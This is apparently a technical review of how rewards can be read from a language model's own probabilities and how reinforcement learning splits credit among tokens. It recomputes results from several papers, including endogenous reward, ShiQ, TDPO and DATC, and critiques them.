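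For the prompt with four possible responses, a perfect model of the demonstrators has an average return of 1.475. The new policy always writes the A response and gets a return of 2. It does better than the demonstrators without learning anything new about what they value, because it never samples the worse responses they sometimes write.

Developers usually replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy is then the sharpened distribution over whole responses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) also gives this result. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a reward temperature of $\tau$, the exponent is $1+\tau/\lambda$. Li and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 in their experiment. With undiscounted rewards and a reward temperature of 1, the exponent would be 101, and the best policy would almost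 always give the most probable response.

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training can't help because the new model is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. But with an entropy bonus, the original model is also optimal for its own extracted reward before the first round. A second round is useless in their theorem because the policy already gives the same response every time and can't become any sharper. With weaker sharpening, further rounds do have an effect. In the example, squaring the response probabilities a second time raises the probability of A from 71.1% to 94.8%.

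### When likely responses are better

Huang and colleagues ask how self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own judgments of its responses, can work when it can't add information the model lacks. It can make existing information easier to use, because judging a response is often easier than producing it. For example, calculating the probability of a given response is quick, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

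To test whether likely responses are better, they drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. Across six sets of tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, this was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. Compared with greedy decoding, every model did better on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that did better, but some combinations did worse. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

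The failures had two main causes. When the model was poor at a task, its log-probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school maths problems, the method chose short responses, which tend to have higher log-probabilities but leave less room for reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by length or choosing the most common final answer usually gave larger improvements.

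Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the selected responses, so that users would not have to generate 50 each time. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms for Phi-3.5-mini on competition maths, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school maths. A Mistral model gained 9% on competition maths, with a margin of error of nearly 6. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

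Finding the most probable response by sampling can take many samples. If each token of a 500-token response has a probability of about 0.98, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00004, and it would take about 24,000 samples on average to see it once. Reinforcement learning is difficult when the two most probable responses are nearly tied, because their rewards are then nearly equal and training has to be extremely precise to prefer the right one. But picking the highest-scoring response from a set of samples works however small the gap in scores is.

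For an undiscounted reward, training on the endogenous reward and sharpening have the same target, because the constant $V(x)$ doesn't affect the ranking of responses to a prompt. To justify that target, Li and colleagues derive the link between probability and quality from an assumption about demonstrators. Huang and colleagues instead treat the link as something to check on each task, and the failures they found are a good reason to do so.

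### Why the token rewards are arbitrary

Likelihood training does not fix the overall level of the logits at each position. In the four-response example, the tokens c, d and e each have a logit of 1 after B. Suppose we lower all three by 30. The probability of each response does not change, but the soft value after B falls from 2.10 to −27.90. The endogenous reward for B rises from 0 to 30, and the reward for c falls from 1 to −29. The total for "B c" remains 1.

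*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the same freedom in image classifiers. Adding the same constant to all the logits for an image leaves the predicted labels unchanged but changes the log-sum-exp, which the method uses to score how plausible the image is. In language models, this constant can vary from one text to the next. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), which applies methods from physics to GPT-2, compares differences between logits partly because the partition function may vary unpredictably across prompts.

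A real network's logits have a definite level at each position, but that level depends on the network's architecture and training history as well as the text. If a developer added a penalty that kept every soft value at zero, each token's endogenous reward would become its log-probability, even if the model's output stayed the same. We therefore can't tell whether a large reward on one token reflects the training data or an incidental shift in the logits.

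The total avoids this problem only if every token has equal weight. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight in their experiments, arguing that earlier tokens influence what follows. They multiplied the reward of token $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.95 in most tests, so the soft values no longer cancel. With this discount, the A response in the example has a total of 1.90, while "B c" has 0.90 before the shift and 2.40 after it. The shift reverses the ranking even though it does not change the token probabilities.

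The discount also makes the reward depend mostly on how a response begins. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first 60 tokens carry 95% of the total weight, and the 300th token has a weight of about 0.0000002. Li and colleagues used this version to train a model on maths problems with solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, so in a long solution the final answer had almost no direct effect on the reward. On the RM-Bench benchmark, they used a discount of 0.93 but never let a weight fall below 0.03. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens together have about as much weight as the other 451. The theorems cover undiscounted totals, so these experiments don't test them directly.

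### How well the reward judges responses

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. Li and colleagues extracted the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with three ways of asking the same model for a judgment and with models trained on preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style.

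| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average over difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Asking which response is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 62.3 (normal pairs) | 61.4 |
| Skywork 8B, trained on preferences | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
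| Nemotron 340B, trained on preferences | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The model's accuracy at identifying the better response fell from 62.3% on normal pairs (the figure in the table) to 51.7% on hard ones.

The endogenous reward matches the best trained model overall, even though it needs no preference data. It does best on chat, but is only slightly better than guessing on maths and code, and no better on the hard pairs. The third way of asking for a judgment, scoring each response from 1 to 10, averaged 44.2% and got only 15.5% on code. Results so far below 50% suggest that ties counted as errors, which would make this a weak baseline.

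On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers more varied preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, slightly above the 56.9% for asking which response was better.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reward, which they computed from a frozen copy of the same model. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.4%.

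Sharpening could explain much of this. Azizi and colleagues got the same model to 69.0% on MATH-500 without training, by lowering the temperature at each token, although differences in prompts and settings make the comparison rough. Li and colleagues did not report a greedy or low-temperature baseline. In their example, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a clear, concise solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier responses rather than better mathematics.

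### Frequent text and good text

Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses that are common in the training data tend to get a high reward. They deal with this in their theorems by assuming that the demonstrators are near-optimal, meaning that they choose better responses more often. This assumption is reasonable for carefully checked solutions but much less so for the web text used in pretraining. The paper nevertheless applies its claim to pretrained models too.

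Suppose 60% of answers online say that swallowed chewing gum stays in the body for seven years, and 40% correctly say that it passes through within days. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies will give the myth a reward 0.41 higher than the correct answer. Training on this reward would make the model repeat the myth more often. Li and colleagues warn that their method could amplify errors and biases in this way, and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

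The reward read from a model's probabilities depends on which kind of writer the prompt leads the model to imitate. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for four domains and had it compare responses written for different audiences. With the academic instructions, it identified the preferred academic response 76.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% with the entertainment instructions. Each set of instructions worked best in its own domain.

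Asking the model for a judgment goes further, because the probability of "Yes" after the prompt "Is the answer correct?" reflects how people respond to a claim rather than how often they make it. A model trained on many articles debunking the chewing-gum myth might give the myth as an answer but reject it when asked to check it. On RM-Bench, asking whether a response was good worked worse overall than the endogenous reward, but better on maths and on the hard pairs. This is some evidence that judgments help when the better response isn't the more natural one. But judgments are still predictions of text, so asking for one won't catch a mistake that most people endorse.

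### Why another study found no correlation

Wulfmeier and colleagues found almost no correlation between likelihood-derived rewards and quality, which seems to conflict with these results. Pooling responses to many prompts and discounting the rewards, both discussed above, could have hidden a real relationship. But pooling is probably not the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also pooled responses to different problems and still found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities for every combination of model and task they examined. They used log-probabilities without soft values. Easy problems could account for part of their result, since a model is likely to be both more confident and more accurate on them.

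The discount can also make the total depend on length. At a discount of 0.99, for example, soft values of 20 would add 0.2 to the total for each extra token, regardless of the text's quality.

Length matters even without a discount. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1 on average and each word is one token, a 40-word summary will score about 20 lower than a 20-word one, even though it has more chances to share words with the reference. The correlation was also close to zero for school maths, but length is a less obvious explanation there because only the final answer counts. Huang and colleagues found log-probability a relatively poor guide to accuracy on those problems when they trained Phi-3.5-mini, so the signal may be weak.

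A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by sampling several responses to each prompt and ranking them by total log-probability, by log-probability per token, and by the discounted reward. If both log-probability rankings predicted quality and the reward ranking did not, the soft values would be the cause.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A model's log-probabilities reflect both what its trainers rewarded and what was already common in its data. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to isolate the trainers' reward by comparing responses from before and after preference training. They first used a known reward to train Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, to avoid toxic language.

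They then trained a new reward model to score non-toxic responses from the trained model above toxic responses from the original. The reward model scored each whole response using a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation. The training objective penalized ranking a pair incorrectly twice as much as it rewarded ranking it correctly by the same margin.

In a small demonstration with 500 sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]", the recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. On real comments, its accuracy in classifying toxicity was 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Both results were slightly better than those of the reward used in training.

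A recovered reward that classifies text better than the original can't be an exact copy of it. Joselowitz and colleagues also selected the pairs by toxicity, which gave the method strong information about the objective that someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would not have. As they acknowledge, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so a reward that classifies text well may still miss part of the objective the model learned.

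### Adding checked answers

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, criticise the endogenous reward for "mimetic bias", by which they mean that it favours likely reasoning over valid reasoning. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check, and combines their logits into a consensus model. Writing $D(s)$ for the KL divergence between the model in training and this consensus after text $s$, the new token reward is

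$$\tau \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \beta\big[D(s) - \gamma D(s')\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The soft values of the endogenous reward have cancelled, so the free constant no longer matters. Chen and colleagues also claim in an appendix that the softmax makes the endogenous reward unique, because it forces the probabilities to add up to one. This is wrong, since the probabilities add up to one whatever constant we add to the logits. The final formula doesn't need the claim.

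The term in brackets has the form of potential-based shaping. With a fixed potential, it could speed up learning but not change which policy is best. Here the potential changes as the model trains, so it is less clear that the best policy stays the same. The rest of the reward is still the base model's log-probability, and new information about correctness has to come from the checked solutions. These also enter through a separate loss that pulls the model's logits towards the consensus. The check relies on a verifier or known answers, so the method needs some outside supervision.

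On the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B scored 46.2% without further training, 53.9% with the endogenous reward and 65.2% with LC-ERD. STaR, an older method that also trains on a model's own correct solutions, reached 52.1%, so access to correct answers alone doesn't explain the gain. Removing the potential lowered LC-ERD's score to 58.4%. Chen and colleagues also report a large rise in "logic consistency", but they measure it by agreement with the same consensus that the method trains the model to match.

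Their proof that the filtered reward is unbiased assumes that a solution with a correct final answer also has valid reasoning, but one of their own examples contradicts this. In it, a model makes a sign error and then a factorisation error, which together happen to produce the correct answer, $x = 4$. A check of the final answer would accept this solution, including both wrong steps.

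## How the level changes credit for individual tokens

Credit assignment means working out how strongly an outcome should raise or lower the probability of each token that came before it. Splitting a single reward for the whole response into a separate reward for each token doesn't change the training updates on average, only how noisy they are, as long as the token rewards add up to the same total and training follows the basic formula. But practical training methods depart from that formula, and token rewards often don't add up to the reward they replace, so token-level credit can still change what a model learns.

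### The same average update

The basic formula, REINFORCE, takes a response $y$ sampled from the model and moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that most increases the log-probability of token $y_t$. Every token gets the same credit, which is the return of the whole response. These updates, averaged over the model's own responses, raise the expected return as fast as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version as simple and scalable, but adds that a single final reward makes it hard to tell which tokens caused success or failure.

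If each token has its own reward, its credit needs to include only the rewards from its own position onwards, since it can't affect earlier ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r(s_k, y_k)$$

This is the return minus the rewards earned before position $t$, which depend only on the text so far. Subtracting any function $b(s)$ of the text so far leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one:

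$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a function a baseline. Any two token rewards with the same totals differ only by potential-based shaping, which lowers the credit of the token after text $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The potential is therefore a baseline, as *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the expected gradient unchanged in decision processes generally, but can make the updates noisier.

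### Where the noise comes from

For the prompt with four possible responses, suppose the model picks A or B equally often and, after B, picks c, d or e equally often. It samples "B c", which has a return of 1. If the whole reward comes at the end, c gets a credit of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises c's logit by 2/3 and lowers those of d and e by 1/3 each, even though all three tokens are equally good. These changes average out over many samples, but they add noise to each update.

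The table compares three ways to divide the same return of 1. In each case, d and e get the same reward as c.

| Reward for B | Reward for c | Reward for ending | Credit for c | Average change in c's logit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 22.2 |

The choice of division can remove the noise or multiply it by 100. It doesn't affect the credit for B, which is 1 in every row because the first token's credit always includes the whole return.

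Reducing the noise in the choice between A and B requires a baseline for the prompt. Without one, sampling A raises A's logit by 1 and sampling B lowers it by 0.5, for an average rise of 0.25. Subtracting the average return of 1.5 gives A a credit of 0.5 and B a credit of −0.5. Either sample then raises A's logit by 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, approximates this baseline with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts that average from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and gives the resulting credit, known as the advantage, to every token of the response.

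*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the shared credit into a token's own contribution and the contributions of the other tokens, which it treats as noise. This noise grows with the length of the sequence. If 500 tokens contribute independently and with equal variance, the total has 500 times the variance of a single contribution. This analysis works if a token's contribution means its full effect on the expected return. If it means only the immediate reward, the token partly causes the later rewards, so removing them would remove some of the signal.

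### What breaks the equality

A discount makes the return depend on where each reward falls, so two divisions of the same total set different goals. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) interprets a widely used way of estimating credit as shaping followed by an extra discount. The extra discount biases the expected gradient, which shaping alone leaves unchanged.

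Learned value functions, which are networks that predict the return from a partial text, can also introduce bias. Many methods use these predictions in place of the rewards that actually followed, so prediction errors affect the average update. The errors don't affect it if the prediction serves only as a baseline.

Clipping in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, typically stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by about 20% in the direction the token's credit favours. In the table, PPO would limit how far c rises under the division that gives it a credit of 1, and how far it falls under the one that gives it −10. With clipping, the pushes on c, d and e no longer have to cancel.

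Normalisation changes how much each response counts relative to the others if it divides their credits by different numbers. If every credit in the batch is divided by the same number, only the size of the step changes.

A proxy token reward, summed over a response, may give a different total from the real reward. Training then optimizes a different objective, and results may improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to how the reward is divided among tokens. A fair test of token-level credit has to keep each response's total the same.

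### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Imitation*, ran a test that comes close to this. They fine-tuned the four base models from their comparison with SPIN, using demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset in which other language models wrote many of the answers. They saved a copy of each model halfway through. The token reward is the log-probability under the finished model minus the log-probability under the half-trained one:

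$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

Dense-Path REINFORCE then trains the finished model further on its own responses to the same prompts. It credits each token with the sum of these rewards from that token to the end of the response.

Without the subtraction, the reward would favour short responses, as log-probabilities usually do. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response scores −69 and a 200-token response scores −139. Li and colleagues show that a model maximising the summed log-probability should end its response wherever ending is the most likely next step. If the half-trained model gives the same tokens a probability of 0.48, the subtraction changes the two scores to 4.1 and 8.2.

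This removes the large penalty for length but may leave a mild bias toward longer responses. On responses sampled from the finished model, the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. At the start of training, additional tokens therefore tend to increase the reward slightly. The results tables don't include response lengths, so it is hard to know whether longer answers led to more favorable judgments from the AI judge.

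The subtraction also changes the goal. The finished model's log-probability is a shaped version of the reward that Li and colleagues infer from fine-tuning, so the two have the same expected gradient. The log-ratio has different totals, which are higher for responses that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, so training on it keeps moving the model in the same direction.

The experiments support this change of goal more than they support the original theory. Models trained on the log-probability alone won 40.3% to 50.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models they started from, while those trained on the log-ratio won 55.2% to 66.8%. The log-ratio worked best with a checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint makes the rewards too large and noisy, while a later one is so similar to the finished model that little signal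 remains.

### The same reward, given only at the end

The most useful comparison is with a version that adds up the same log-ratios but gives the total only at the end-of-sequence token. For the first three tests, the figures are each version's win rate against the fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4o, with ties counting as half a win. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10. In each cell, the first figure is for the end-of-sequence reward and the second is for token rewards.

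| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9 / 60.6 | 60.3 / 62.5 | 60.8 / 62.7 | 5.96 / 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.9 / 57.3 | 54.6 / 55.2 | 54.0 / 59.8 | 7.09 / 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 / 61.0 | 49.8 / 60.7 | 47.3 / 59.3 | 5.14 / 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.6 / 66.7 | 58.0 / 58.9 | 64.5 / 66.8 | 5.48 / 5.54 |

Token rewards did better than a reward at the end in all 16 comparisons. The average gain in win rate was 2.1 points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and 12.4 points for Mistral. The Mistral version with the reward at the end did worse than the model it started from.

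Li and colleagues conclude that token-level returns assign credit better. But both versions have the same total reward and no discount, so their expected gradients are equal under the basic policy-gradient formula. The difference must come from gradient noise, departures from that formula, or chance.

Lower noise is a plausible explanation for the gap. With token rewards, each token's credit can leave out whatever the response earned before that token. If the rewards are independent and equally variable, this removes about half the variance from the average token's credit. It would help even if the rewards were poor at identifying good tokens. The experiment also used only one response per prompt, so neither version could subtract the average reward of several responses, as GRPO does. A simple check would be to sample more responses for the end-reward version, which should shrink the gap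 if noise is the cause.

The software also used clipping, a small penalty for drifting and other stabilising steps, any of which could have affected the two versions differently. The 16 comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, with no repeated runs. On a test of 800 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. Gains of one or two points are therefore weak evidence, and the large gap for Mistral may reflect one run that went wrong.

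Another variant shows how much these other factors can matter. It puts the finished model's soft values back into the token rewards, which changes each credit only by a baseline. If it also subtracts the half-trained model's log-probability, it has the same expected gradient as the full method, yet its win rates were 1.8 to 8.9 points lower. The published formula omits that subtraction. If the experiments followed that formula, the variant has the same expected gradient as the log-probability reward, which it beat by 7.9 to 13.7 points. Either way, two rewards with the same expected gradient produced noticeably different models.

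Li and colleagues also tried discounts between 0.93 and 0.99, and all four models did best with no discount. Discounting changes the goal itself, so the identity doesn't apply to this result.

### Spreading an end reward backwards

Another approach trains the model to satisfy the soft Bellman equation directly. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, started from the relation between neighbouring soft values and added it up along a path. Without a discount, the rest of any response must satisfy

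$$V(s_t) = \sum_{k \ge t} \big[ r(s_k,y_k) - \tau \log \pi(y_k \mid s_k) \big]$$

"Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning" proves that a policy and a value function that satisfy the one-step relation for every state and action are optimal. Path consistency learning therefore trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of this relation. As in IQ-Learn, one set of logits can provide both sides.

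The relation holds for every continuation, including bad ones, so the method can learn from text written by someone else or by an earlier version of the model. Basic REINFORCE needs fresh responses from the current model. Hard Q-values have no equivalent relation over several steps, because the rewards that follow a poor choice don't determine the value of the best one.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, adapted this idea to language models. The first obstacle was the arbitrary level of a trained model's logits. If the reward is zero everywhere, the reference policy is already optimal and training should change nothing. But the soft values computed from its logits vary from one position to the next, so a naive loss would start changing the model anyway. Clavier and colleagues solved this by measuring each soft value relative to the reference model's, which is another use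 of shaping. Let $V(s)$ be $\tau$ times the difference between the log-sum-exps of the two models' logits. For a reward that comes only at the end, the loss for a response is

$$\sum_t \left( R(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)} - V(s_t) \right)^2$$

where $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the response from position $t$. Unlike likelihood training, this loss gives the level of the logits a definite meaning.

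The sum over the rest of the response carries the reward back to earlier tokens. Suppose training begins at the reference policy in the four-response example, with a penalty strength of 1. For "B c", the expression in brackets is 1 at all three positions, so the first update affects the choice of B. A one-step loss compares only neighbouring positions. At first, there is a mismatch at the end-of-sequence token but none at B or c, so the reward moves back by one token per update. If each response has its own table of logits, a reward at the end of a 500-token response needs 500 updates to reach the first token. Clavier and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly.

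The soft value also acts as a learned baseline. The prompt's correct soft value is 1.62. Once the model has learned it, but before its probabilities have changed, the expression for the prompt is 0.38 for the A response and −0.62 for "B c". Training then raises the probability of the A response and lowers that of "B c". At the optimum, the log-ratios equal these values and both expressions are zero.

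In the experiments, token-level training with ShiQ seemed to help most when there were intermediate rewards to use. On two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, each response had a single reward, and ShiQ did about as well as CoPG, which treats the whole response as one action. This is unsurprising, since both methods aim for the same optimal policy, though ShiQ didn't need responses in pairs. On BFCL-V3, where a model calls software functions over several turns, ShiQ used the reward for each turn and outperformed CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO.

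Clavier and colleagues also tested a 5 × 5 grid where an agent could collect a reward of 4 on the way to a final reward of 3. Only ShiQ consistently collected both. The other methods learned from the final reward alone, so this comparison mostly shows the benefit of more information. A response-level method that received the total reward could, in principle, also learn that collecting both rewards, for a total of 7, is better than collecting only the final 3.

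### Token-level DPO

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a different preference loss. Its method, TDPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that compares how far the trained model has moved from the reference policy along each of the two responses. This distance is the sum, over token positions, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

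The token-level derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues needs no such term. The difference arises because Zeng and colleagues score each token by the average return when the reference policy generates the rest of the response, while the exact optimum uses the soft value. These values can differ, as with the continuations with returns of 1, 0 and 0, so TDPO's ideal policy is generally not a softmax over whole responses.

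Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO balances quality and variety better than DPO on film-review sentiment and single-turn dialogue. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results for two chatbots trained with each method. On Arena-Hard, TDPO scored 25.9% against DPO's 29.4% for Qwen2 7B, and 23.4% against 25.9% for Llama 3 8B, with confidence intervals of about 2 points either way. On MT-Bench, TDPO scored 0.18 higher than DPO for Llama and 0.02 lower for Qwen.

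### Credit from a reward model's gradients

The methods described so far get token credit from the language model's own probabilities. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets it from a separate reward model that scores complete responses. Its method, DATC, calculates how the score would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. It uses this to compute $d_t$, an estimate of whether making the chosen token more likely would raise or lower the score.

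GRPO provides the response's advantage $A$. DATC multiplies it at each position by the weight

$$w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A d_t/\kappa)}{\sum_k \exp(A d_k/\kappa)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\kappa$ controls how concentrated the weights are. If $A d_t/\kappa$ is 1 for one token and 0 for two others, the weights are 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64. The weights always average 1, and in the main experiments none could exceed 4. In a good response, DATC reinforces most strongly the tokens that seem to raise the score. In a bad one, it most strongly suppresses those that seem to lower it.

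Because the weight depends on which token the model chose, DATC changes the average update as well as the noise, whereas subtracting a baseline changes only the noise. The estimate $d_t$ also differs from a soft Q-value because it is based on small changes to one token with the rest of the response fixed, while a different token would normally lead to different text afterwards.

The table shows win rates against reference answers, as percentages. The DATC figures are averages over three runs.

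| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO / DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO / DATC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 37.4 / 49.6 | 28.5 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 / 73.7 | 73.6 / 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7 / 12.6 | 2.8 / 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 / 27.1 | 8.4 / 9.4 |

The gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC runs, and there is no standard deviation for GRPO. The gain for the Qwen base model is much larger than run-to-run variation in DATC could explain. DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to the computing time.

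Hu and colleagues also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response. On the Qwen base model, this lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, below ordinary GRPO's. The shuffled version had the same weights, so the benefit came from putting them on the right tokens.

### Finding errors and training better models

A token score can be good at finding mistakes without being useful for training. The examples are mostly small and hand-picked, such as the coloured salary error in the DPO study. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone earns 10 dollars an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the first "2" got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little. Hu and colleagues show a response that lists "Tap water" as a factor supporting wildlife in the Amazon, where DATC put a high weight on suppressing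 "water". *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* uses log-probabilities that respond to relevant tokens to guide a search for better text, without training the model on them.

Evidence about training has to come from comparing trained models. The shuffling test is the most direct comparison because it connects where the credit goes to the quality of the result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) provides another fairly clean test, using tasks with several automatic checks. One check covers only the tags around a tool call, so its reward can go to those tags alone. The new method and the older one calculated the same advantages and differed only in which tokens received them. Accuracy at writing database queries was 1.3 and 1.6 points higher with the new method in two comparisons. One model trained with it passed the older method's final accuracy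 after 60 of 100 training steps. One would expect less noise to produce this pattern of faster learning and a modest final gain.

Other comparisons change more than where credit is assigned. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adds token rewards to GRPO under otherwise identical settings. Its method, P2T, raised average accuracy on three competition maths tests by 4.0 to 12.2 points. The paper attributes this gain largely to finer credit assignment, because P2T added no new training data. But the token rewards come from a model that had already learned to judge reasoning steps, so they also carry information that the final answer lacks. When Hu and colleagues applied P2T to general chat, it scored 36.4% on AlpacaEval, about the same as GRPO's 37.4%. RED, which rewards each token by how much it changes a reward model's score for the text so far, reached only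 13.2%.

Larger units may sometimes work better than tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 56 credit assignment methods, whose units range from single tokens to reasoning steps and whole turns. All of these fit the token decision process. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) represent a step reward by placing it on the step's last token and giving the other tokens zero.

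In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), step rewards trained multi-turn agents better than token rewards did, and the paper suggests that very fine-grained rewards add noise. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly describes token log-ratios as highly variable and prone to overfitting. Adding up the log-ratios within a step lets some of their errors cancel, but it also hides which token in the step was wrong.
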